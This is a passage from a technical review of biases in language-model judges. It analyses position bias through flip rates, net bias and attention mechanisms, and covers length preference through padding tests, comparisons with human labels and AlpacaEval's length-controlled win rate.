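The measure also has a problem. If there are no ties, or if each tie counts as half a win for each slot, net position bias can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B has a flip rate of 0.189, so its net bias could be at most about 0.095, but the reported value is 0.192. The same mismatch occurs for 9 of the 17 judges with both values.

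Ties are one possible reason for the mismatch between the two measures, since MT-Bench allows them. Suppose a judge favors neither slot but declares a tie in 10% of its verdicts, so each slot wins 45% of the time. If the calculation keeps ties in the total, the first slot's share is 0.05 below one half, and the judge appears to have a position bias of 0.05. The two measures also come from separate sets of runs, which could explain part of the mismatch. A difference such as 0.045 against 0.083 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 has more position bias than GPT-4o.

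The flip rates avoid this problem, but they include verdicts that would have changed even without a change in order. Repeated runs give a rough estimate of how many. Ten of the judges saw each pair three times, and Norman and colleagues report how often a run agreed with the majority of the three. When the runs split two to one, one of the three runs is outside the majority and two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs disagree about twice as often as a single run falls outside the majority. For GPT-5.4, 3.5% of runs were outside the majority, so two identical prompts should produce different verdicts about 7.0% of the time. Subtracting that from its flip rate of 11.4% leaves 4.4 points attributable to order.

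| Judge | Released | Flip rate | Estimated change on repetition | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 18.1% | 11.4% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 7.0% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.9 |
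| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 0.2 |
| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | 5.2% | 5.4% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 4.2% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.1% | 5.6% | −1.5 |

These differences are imprecise estimates, as the negative values show. If each repeated run combined the verdicts from both orders, the estimated noise is probably too high and the difference too low. Still, the results lie between about −2 and 7 points, close to the 1 to 6 that Lukassen and colleagues found for their 2026 judges. The same calculation gives much larger values for some older or smaller judges: about 18 points for Qwen 3 8B, 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for GPT-4o-mini (GPT-4o wasn't in this part of the study). So the two studies conflict less than the net bias figures suggest.

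GPT-5.4-mini has one of the lowest net biases, at 0.013, but is also one of the less repeatable judges. It changed 13.7% of its verdicts after a swap, more than GPT-5.4 did. Most of those changes were probably noise, which favours neither slot and so adds little to the net figure.

### A judge that nearly always picked the second summary

A much newer judge than those of 2023 also showed a strong order effect. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on SummEval, a dataset of text summaries with quality ratings by experts and crowdworkers. They turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and showed each pair to the judges in both orders at temperature 0. The prompt asked for a single letter (A, B, or C for a tie) and allowed no explanation.

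They estimated each judge's lean with a statistical model that separates it from the quality of the summaries. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the preference for summary A over summary B, and let $\beta$ be the judge's pull towards the first slot. The log-odds that the judge prefers summary A are then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 2(\theta + \beta) \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad 2(\theta - \beta) \text{ when A comes second}.$$

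A swap reverses the sign of $\beta$ and leaves $\theta$ alone, so the difference between the two orders reveals the lean.

For two equally good summaries, $\theta$ is 0, so the estimate of $\beta$ determines how often the judge would pick the summary in the second slot when it doesn't declare a tie. The last three columns below count the pairs whose verdict depended on order.

| Judge | Estimated $\beta$ | Second slot chosen on an even pair | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other inconsistent |
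|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. Chance can't plausibly explain that split. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same prompt and showed no detectable lean toward either slot, so asking for a single letter doesn't make every judge biased.

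The result is hard to reconcile with the same model's behaviour on MT-Bench, where Norman and colleagues measured a flip rate of 12.3% and a net position bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0. The model's weights presumably hadn't changed, so the difference must come mostly from the task and the prompt.

### A comparison of two small OpenAI judges

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a smaller study, found an apparent drop in position bias from GPT-4o-mini to its successor, GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair. Answer A won the majority of runs on 21 of the 29 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the GPT-4o-mini result differed significantly from an even split.

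The study can't support that conclusion. The two judges' results differ by four questions, which could easily happen by chance. Answer A also always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from GPT-4o, so GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own writing rather than the first slot, as Yagubyan acknowledges. According to the description of the method, the order of the answers varied at random between runs, but the analysis treats A as the answer in first place. If A instead means GPT-4o-mini's answer, whatever its position, then A's wins don't measure position bias. In the MT-Bench runs by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had almost the same net position bias, 0.047 and 0.050.

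When the judges evaluated the same question repeatedly at temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against that judge's own majority. At temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper calls this a flip rate, but it measures instability across repeated runs and doesn't compare verdicts between the two orders.

### How task, measure and settings can reconcile the results

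Several models appear in more than one of these studies, so comparing results for the same judge shows how much other factors matter. The table below compares three of these models. For GPT-4o, the results of Lukassen and colleagues can be converted to net position bias. An answer won about 22 points less often in second place than in first, so the first slot's share of wins exceeds 50% by half that difference, or about 11 points.

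| Judge | Test | Verdict requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 439 preference pairs (Lukassen and colleagues) | explanation, then A or B | net bias about 0.11, towards the first slot |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | A, B or tie | net bias 0.045 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | A, B or tie | net bias 0.041, flip rate 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SummEval (Zhang and colleagues) | one letter, ties allowed | second slot both times on 794 pairs, first slot on 1 |
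| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | A, B or tie | net bias 0.047, flip rate 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SummEval (Zhang and colleagues) | one letter, ties allowed | second slot both times on 273 pairs, first slot on 27 |

Changing the test more than halves GPT-4o's measured lean. That drop is larger than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, even before allowing for the doubts about ties. Showing that one judge is less biased than another therefore requires testing both on the same pairs with the same prompt. Comparing a 2023 result with a 2026 result from another study could produce a trend in either direction.

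The choice of pairs matters because order affects verdicts more when the answers are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues built their test from two answers by the same model. The labelled comparisons in MT-Bench also pair strong models with weak ones, and most judges can easily choose between those answers. Easier pairs therefore account for part of the drop from GPT-4's 35% flip rate in 2023 to the newest judges' 4% to 18% on MT-Bench. Lukassen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving old and new judges the same 439 pairs.

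When a judge must choose between A and B, any bias it has decides the verdict on pairs it would otherwise rate equal. If the judge can declare a tie, it may do so in both orders, and the pair then counts as consistent. But judges don't always use this option. Claude Haiku 4.5 had it on SummEval and still picked the second slot hundreds of times.

Explanations could account for much of the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5's order effect on SummEval and the small order effects of the 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues. Those judges compared the answers in writing before they chose, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose at once. The typed decision models also give no explanation, and all eight were biased. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose at once too and had almost no lean toward either position, so some models appear to avoid the bias without writing an explanation.

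The two studies also tested different generations of models. Norman and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lukassen and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The later models may have improved further, but the studies used different pairs, prompts and reasoning settings, so their results can't show whether they did.

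Claude Haiku is the clearest unresolved case. Version 4.5 almost entirely favoured the summary shown second, while version 5.5 had no measurable position bias on preference pairs. The change could come from a new training recipe or from the requirement, applied only to version 5.5, to write an explanation. Testing both versions on the same summaries, with and without an explanation, would show how much each factor contributed.

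## Why order effects arise and what makes them fade

A judge's order effect can shrink because the judge loses its preference for one slot, or because it gets better at telling answers apart, so that the same preference decides fewer verdicts. The flip rate falls in both cases, but in the second, the order effect will return when the judge compares answers it can barely distinguish.

### Where a preference for a slot could come from

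A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each of the model's layers, a mechanism called attention lets tokens take in information from other tokens. Most chat models use a causal mask, which limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. A judge therefore processes the first answer without access to the second, but can use the first when it processes the second.

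Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that a causal mask favours early text and that the effect grows with the number of layers. Early tokens influence later ones directly and also through all the tokens in between. Let $P_t(j)$ be the share of a token's context that comes from token $j$ after $t$ layers. For every token after the first,

$$P_t(j) \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t},$$

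where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this upper limit falls by 10% per layer for the 101st token and by 50% for the 501st. With enough layers, nearly all of the context comes from the very first token.

Position encodings, which represent the order of the tokens, can counteract the pull towards the start. Two common kinds weaken attention between distant tokens and so favour recent text. In a judge's prompt, that would help the second answer, which is closer to the verdict. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, these encodings offset part of the pull. Under the theory, a judge could therefore favour either answer. However, the theory applies to simplified networks that contain only attention layers, and a judge's prompt begins with the instruction, not the first answer.

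*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found a similar cause in working language models on a different task, finding the value stored under a given key in a list of 50 pairs. The models' attention depended on where the pair was in the list, which the paper traces to the causal mask and to parts of the model's internal state that rise or fall steadily with position.

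If attention causes position bias in judges too, changing it should remove the bias. Shi and colleagues write that methods that alter position encodings and causal attention are effective at eliminating position bias, but developers can't apply them to closed models because they can't access the models' internals. The study by Shi and colleagues measured position bias in judges but didn't try any of these methods.

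A judge may also prefer a label. Models can favour the letter A in multiple-choice tests, whatever option it stands for, and a judge that ends its explanation with A or B is answering a two-option question. Some direct evidence comes from the judge Claude-v1, which became much more consistent when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants. It still failed to give a consistent verdict on more than 40% of pairs, so the label can't have been the whole cause. Lukassen and colleagues cite three studies of how option names affect typed decision models, but earlier tests of such models mostly concerned decisions other than judging.

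An ordinary position swap can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because the first answer is always labeled A. To separate them, a researcher would also have to label the first answer B and the second A. A judge that had favored the first answer because of its letter would then favor the second, while one that had favored it because of its position would still favor the first.

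### A simple model of a flipped verdict

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Let $q$ be the quality gap between the two answers, positive if the first is better. Let $k$ be how well the judge sees that gap, and $b$ a fixed pull towards the first slot (negative if the judge favours the second). The judge picks the first answer when

$$kq + b > 0.$$

After a swap the gap becomes $-q$, but the pull stays the same. The verdict therefore flips when $|kq| < |b|$, that is, when the pull is stronger than the difference the judge sees. If $q$ follows a standard normal distribution, most pairs are fairly close and a few are far apart, and

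$$\text{flip rate} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|b|}{k}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The table shows the result for $b = 0.5$.

| How well the judge sees the gap ($k$) | Largest gap the pull can overturn | Flip rate | Net position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 10% | 0.05 |

The pull is the same in every row, yet the flip rate falls by almost three quarters. Net position bias falls by the same proportion, because it is half the flip rate when every flip goes to the same slot. Either measure can therefore drop even when the pull hasn't changed.

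### Tests on pairs with different quality gaps

Under this model, swapping the order of two answers should change a judge's verdict mostly when the answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues had 15 judges compare the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench. Every judge was least consistent on models that won about half of their comparisons, and more consistent as the win rate approached 0 or 100%.

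They also fitted a regression to see which factors predicted position consistency. On MT-Bench, leaving out the quality gap increased the unexplained variation by 25%, and leaving out the judge's identity had almost exactly the same effect. On DevBench, a set of software design tasks, the increases were 24% for the quality gap and 153% for the judge. A wide quality gap helps on both benchmarks, but the choice of judge matters much more on DevBench.

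Part of this relationship follows from how the researchers measured the quality gap. They calculated it from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and counted each flipped pair as a tie. Ties pull the win rate towards one half, so the measured gap can't exceed half the position consistency. If a judge flips on 50% of pairs, the measured gap can't exceed 0.25, however different the answers are.

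*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the gap from human ratings. It uses 200 school texts from CLEAR, where teachers compared texts by how easy they are for students to understand, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which human raters scored from 1 to 6. Six judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. The first two columns show how often each judge chose the same text in both orders, for the quarter of CLEAR pairs with the smallest gap and the quarter with the largest. The last two show what share of its flips favoured the first slot.

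| Judge | Consistent, closest pairs | Consistent, farthest pairs | Flips to first slot, CLEAR | Flips to first slot, ASAP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

All six judges were more consistent on the pairs with the widest gaps, on both ASAP 2.0 and CLEAR. The model predicts this, but it makes the change too abrupt. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 20% of all CLEAR pairs. If only the smallest gaps mattered, all of these flips would fall in the closest quarter of pairs, and the judge would flip on 80% of that quarter. It flipped on 34%, so more than half of its flips came from pairs with wider gaps. Some of those flips could be due to chance. Others may occur because,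 as Brocai and Becker point out, a judge may treat two texts as close when people rate them far apart.

The direction of the flips is harder to explain with a fixed pull. Four of the six judges favoured the first slot on CLEAR and the second on ASAP 2.0. A preference for early text or for the letter A should favour the same slot whatever the texts are about, so neither preference alone can explain the reversal. The pull $b$ seems to depend on the task as well as the judge. Pulls in opposite directions could cancel out across the many subjects in MT-Bench, which may also explain why GPT-5.4-mini has a net position bias of only 0.013 there.

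Typed decision models provide another test, because they return a probability that shows how close a pair was by the judge's own estimate. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts that such a model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures pool most of the biases in the study, so they don't measure order effects alone.

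### Harder questions and stronger judges

JudgeBench allows a test across judges because one answer in each pair contains a subtle error. A judge that can't find the error has little else to distinguish the answers, so $k$ should be low and the flip rate high. For a judge that can solve the problem, the same pair has a wide gap, because one answer is right and the other is wrong.

Norman and colleagues measured 17 judges' flip rates on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The average rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, but the change varied greatly between judges. The last two columns below show the flip rates after subtracting the share of verdicts that would change just from repeating the judgment, estimated as before.

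| Judge | κ on JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Beyond repetition, MT-Bench (points) | Beyond repetition, JudgeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.289 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 17.9 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.325 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 7.7 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.545 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 4.4 | 3.7 |
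| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 3.8% | 2.2% | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini flip about three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. In the simple model, this would happen if the pull stayed the same and $k$ fell to about a third. Llama 3.3 70B looks fairly stable on MT-Bench, where it flips less often than GPT-5.4, but on JudgeBench the order of the answers decides many of its verdicts.

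Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flip less often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. The decrease means little, since 2.2% of JudgeBench's 350 pairs is about eight pairs, and repetition alone could explain nearly all the flips on both benchmarks. It matters more that these judges show no order effect on JudgeBench either. They also have the highest accuracy there, so most of the pairs probably aren't close for them.

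Across all 17 judges, the correlation between κ and the flip rate on JudgeBench is −0.89. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. The benchmarks also differ in more than difficulty, since MT-Bench labels record preferences and include ties. Even so, the pattern fits the view that order determines the verdict when a judge can't tell which response is better.

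A low flip rate doesn't prove that the judge found the right answer. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had judges assess pairs of solutions to mathematical problems in both orders. When only one solution was correct, judges often recognised it if it came from the model that was better at mathematics overall, but their accuracy was often below 20% if it came from the weaker model. Guessing would give about 25%, because the judges had four possible verdicts, including that both solutions were correct or that neither was.

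The judges were apparently responding to how a solution was written, since Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. In the simple model, the perceived gap between two answers can be wide but favor the wrong one. The judge would then choose that answer in both orders, and a swap test would count it as consistent.

### When the answers improve too

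Judges don't keep comparing the same answers forever. As chatbots improve, their answers may become more alike in quality, and the pairs become harder to separate. If the typical gap shrinks by a factor $s$, the flip rate becomes

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|b|}{ks}\right) - 1,$$

so a narrower gap has the same effect as a judge that sees less well. The table again uses a pull of 0.5.

| Judge and pairs | $k$ | $s$ | Flip rate |
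|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, old pairs | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| New judge, old pairs | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| New judge, somewhat closer pairs | 4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| New judge, much closer pairs | 4 | 0.25 | 38% |
| Old judge, much closer pairs | 1 | 0.25 | 95% |

On a fixed benchmark, the flip rate falls from 38% to 10%. A developer who always compares the latest chatbots could see no improvement over the same period, because the quality gaps between those chatbots shrink as fast as the judges improve. The fixed benchmark shows that the new judge is better, but it understates how often answer order will decide the verdict between two leading models.

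These flips matter less when the developer only needs an overall ranking. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its preference on only 22% of pairs when the order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But the rankings that Brocai and Becker built from the two models' verdicts matched the teachers' ranking almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. If a judge has a clear favourite when two texts are far apart in quality, those verdicts are enough to put most texts in roughly the right place.

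Across the six judges and two datasets, consistency on the farthest pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90), while consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). But the texts varied widely in quality, and a leaderboard of the best chatbots may have few far pairs. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

The prediction is weaker for questions with a definite answer. Two excellent chatbots can still disagree about the result of a calculation, and for a judge that can do the calculation, the gap between their answers is just as large as before.

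### How to tell whether the pull has weakened

From verdicts alone, researchers can estimate the ratio $b/k$, which is the largest quality gap that the pull can overturn, but not the size of $b$ itself. If $k$ and $b$ both double, $kq + b$ doubles too, and every verdict stays the same. Researchers therefore need other evidence to tell whether the pull has changed.

The direction of the remaining flips is one clue. If a judge has a fixed bias toward one slot, they all go to that slot, however rare they become. An answer that moves from first to second place should then lose a share of wins equal to the flip rate. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the excess and the loss in second place were roughly equal for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3.8-27B.

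Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception. Its excess of 6 in 100 matched Qwen3.8-27B's, but it had almost no lean towards either slot. Better discrimination would make flips rarer but not more balanced, so this suggests that the overall pull towards one slot has weakened, at least on these questions. The numbers are small, though, and opposite pulls on different topics would produce the same result. Not all newer judges have lost their lean, since almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's flips went to one slot on each of the two datasets above.

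Probabilities would provide a more direct measure. Suppose $kq + b$ is the log-odds that the judge picks the first slot, that is, the logarithm of the probability of the first slot divided by that of the second. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the quality gap:

$$\frac{(kq + b) + (-kq + b)}{2} = b.$$

If a judge gives reply X a probability of 0.80 in first place and 0.40 in second, the first slot gets 0.80 when X fills it and 0.60 when the other reply does. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so their average, $b$, is 0.90, and the verdict flips. If X gets 0.95 in first place and 0.80 in second, it wins both times, but $b$ is still 0.78. A flip rate would miss this second case. A judge that becomes more confident about everything will also have a larger $b$, so researchers should report $b/k$ next to it.

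The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to verdicts on summaries also separates a judge's position bias from the quality of the texts, but it measures the bias relative to the randomness in the verdicts. By that measure, Claude Haiku 4.5's bias was about four times as strong as GPT-4o-mini's, even though Haiku is more than a year newer.

Swapping the order of the answers often shifts a typed decision model's probability without changing its verdict. For the median model in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, such shifts of more than 0.10 were about as common as flipped verdicts. The researchers don't have these probabilities for judges that write explanations, so they can't check whether a judge like Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose verdicts rarely flip, also has many smaller shifts.

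## Measuring length preference and controlling for it

Swapping two answers changes only their order, so any effect beyond chance must come from the order. Length can't be tested as cleanly, because lengthening an answer adds words that may improve it, worsen it or leave its quality unchanged.

If someone asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, adding a warning that hot water will set the stain makes the answer more useful, while repeating the advice only makes it longer. A judge that favours longer answers will prefer the expanded version in both cases.

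*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) contrasts length with attributes such as gender and race, which should not affect a fair decision. Length should have some effect on a judge's rating, so measuring verbosity bias requires an assumption about how good the longer answer is.

### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer. A share above one half indicates bias only if longer answers are no better on average.

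Saito and colleagues began with this kind of comparison. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, one of which asked for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and they counted a pair as a draw if the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. One model wrote all the answers, so differences between models can't explain the result. But Vicuna's longer answers may have been better, so Saito and colleagues don't treat this experiment as proof of bias.

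The measure can also hide a bias. If the long answers in a dataset come from a model that rambles, a judge with a strong preference for length might pick them only half the time, because their poor quality offsets their length. Testing two judges on the same pairs removes differences between datasets. Even then, a more accurate judge may pick longer answers more often because it detects more of the useful content they add.

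### Padding tests

A padding test tries to add length without adding quality. In CALM, Ye and colleagues do this with 500 questions from mathematics and science datasets:

1. GPT-4-Turbo receives the official answer to a question and writes two new answers of about the same length. Both must be correct and complete, but one must be less clear, less coherent and less satisfying to the user.
2. GPT-4-Turbo lengthens the worse answer. The prompt asks for sentences that are relevant but redundant, and forbids new information or a change of style.
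3. The judge compares the original pair and the pair with the padded answer, which gives a robustness rate like the one for a position swap.

The six judges that Ye and colleagues tested kept between 88% and 98% of their verdicts.

Padding only the worse answer makes a length penalty hard to detect. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 480 of the 500 original pairs. If it favours length, padding could reverse any of those 480 verdicts. If it penalises length, padding could reverse only the other 20, because the padded answer had already lost in the 480. Apart from chance, its robustness rate then can't fall below 96%, however strong the penalty is. To find a length penalty, a researcher has to pad the better answer.

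A wide quality gap between answers can also hide a weak preference for length. Ye and colleagues suggest that the differences in this dataset are often too clear for a bias to outweigh.

The padding may also change the answer's quality. Repetition wastes the reader's time, so a judge that marks a padded answer down slightly may be right, and the test provides no way to tell a fair deduction from a length penalty. The model that does the padding may add a useful detail or an error despite its instructions.

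A judge can mark down repetition and still favour longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. An answer copied three times over won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking for more detailed answers raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it.

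Hu and colleagues explain this by splitting quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. On this view, GPT-4 responded to length mainly because longer answers contained more information. But a judge can overvalue information. In one of their examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. A test that pads answers with purely redundant text wouldn't detect this bias.

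### Comparing judges with people

Human preferences offer another standard. Saito and colleagues took pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two assistants, and asked whether a judge disagreed with people more often when they had chosen the shorter answer:

$$\text{verbosity bias} = P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose shorter}) - P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose longer}).$$

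A positive value indicates a preference for longer answers and a negative value a preference for shorter ones. The score was 0.428 for GPT-3.5 and 0.328 for GPT-4, which means GPT-4 disagreed with people about 33 percentage points more often when they had chosen the shorter answer. Saito and colleagues call this accuracy parity, because an unbiased judge should be equally accurate on both groups of pairs.

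But even a perfect judge can get a positive score if people make mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, whichever answer is longer.

| | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 560 | 140 |
| Shorter answer is better | 60 | 240 |

A judge that is always right disagrees with people on 140 of the 380 pairs where they chose the shorter answer (37%), and on 60 of the 620 where they chose the longer one (10%). It scores 0.27 even though it has no bias. The people in HH-RLHF tended to choose longer answers, which could account for part of GPT-4's score. The difference between the two judges is harder to explain without bias, because random errors bring a judge's two rates of disagreement closer together. Lower accuracy alone shouldn't have given GPT-3.5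 the higher score.

The measure also treats people's own preference for length as correct. Saito and colleagues accept this because they are interested in judges that replace human labellers in training, where the goal is to copy people. For a developer who wants to know which answer is better, a judge that shares people's bias isn't good enough. The score also combines small and large differences in length, so if a judge favours slightly longer answers but penalises much longer ones, the two effects could cancel. Saito and colleagues therefore recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length.

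People may favour length as much as judges do. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 21,690 comparisons of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. Three people and a GPT-4 judge evaluated each pair. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, the judge picked the longer one about 60% of the time, and people picked it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish.

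This result doesn't necessarily contradict the HH-RLHF result. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge disagrees with them on 120 of those and on 120 of the other 400. The judge also chooses the longer answer 600 times, but its accuracy-parity score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. So a judge can choose the longer answer no more often than people do and still appear biased relative to them. GPT-4 may also have been less able to assess answers in Indian languages, which would bring its share of longer answers closer to one half without making it less biased.

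### The length-controlled win rate

A leaderboard needs to correct for length as well as measure its effect. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers randomised the order of the answers but didn't correct for length, because people in their data had shown similar preferences. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, longer answers proved an easy way to raise a model's score.

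Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, where $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline and $x$ the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

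The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The three terms work as follows.

- The model term is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, apart from length.
- The length term depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra length has less and less effect. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a difference of two gives 0.96. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is positive if the judge favours longer answers and negative if it penalises them.
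- The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ how much that difficulty affects this comparison.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all models' results. They then keep those difficulties fixed and estimate the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. To prevent overfitting, they penalise large coefficients and check the fit on held-out data.

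The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length term set to zero, averaged over all instructions:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is 0. The raw win rate is σ(0.8), or 69%, and the controlled win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%. Length accounts for 14 of the model's 19 points above 50%. If the judge instead penalized longer answers equally strongly, the length term would be −0.6 and the raw win rate would be σ(−0.4), or 40%, which the correction would raise to 55%.

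The length-controlled win rate keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 55% into 45%. Dividing the win rate by answer length wouldn't preserve these properties.

### Testing the correction

To check whether developers could still raise their models' scores by changing answer length, Dubois and colleagues gave six models an extra instruction. One version asked for as much detail as possible, and another for the shortest answer that still contained the necessary information.

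| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Gap, points | Controlled win rate, concise to verbose | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
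| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

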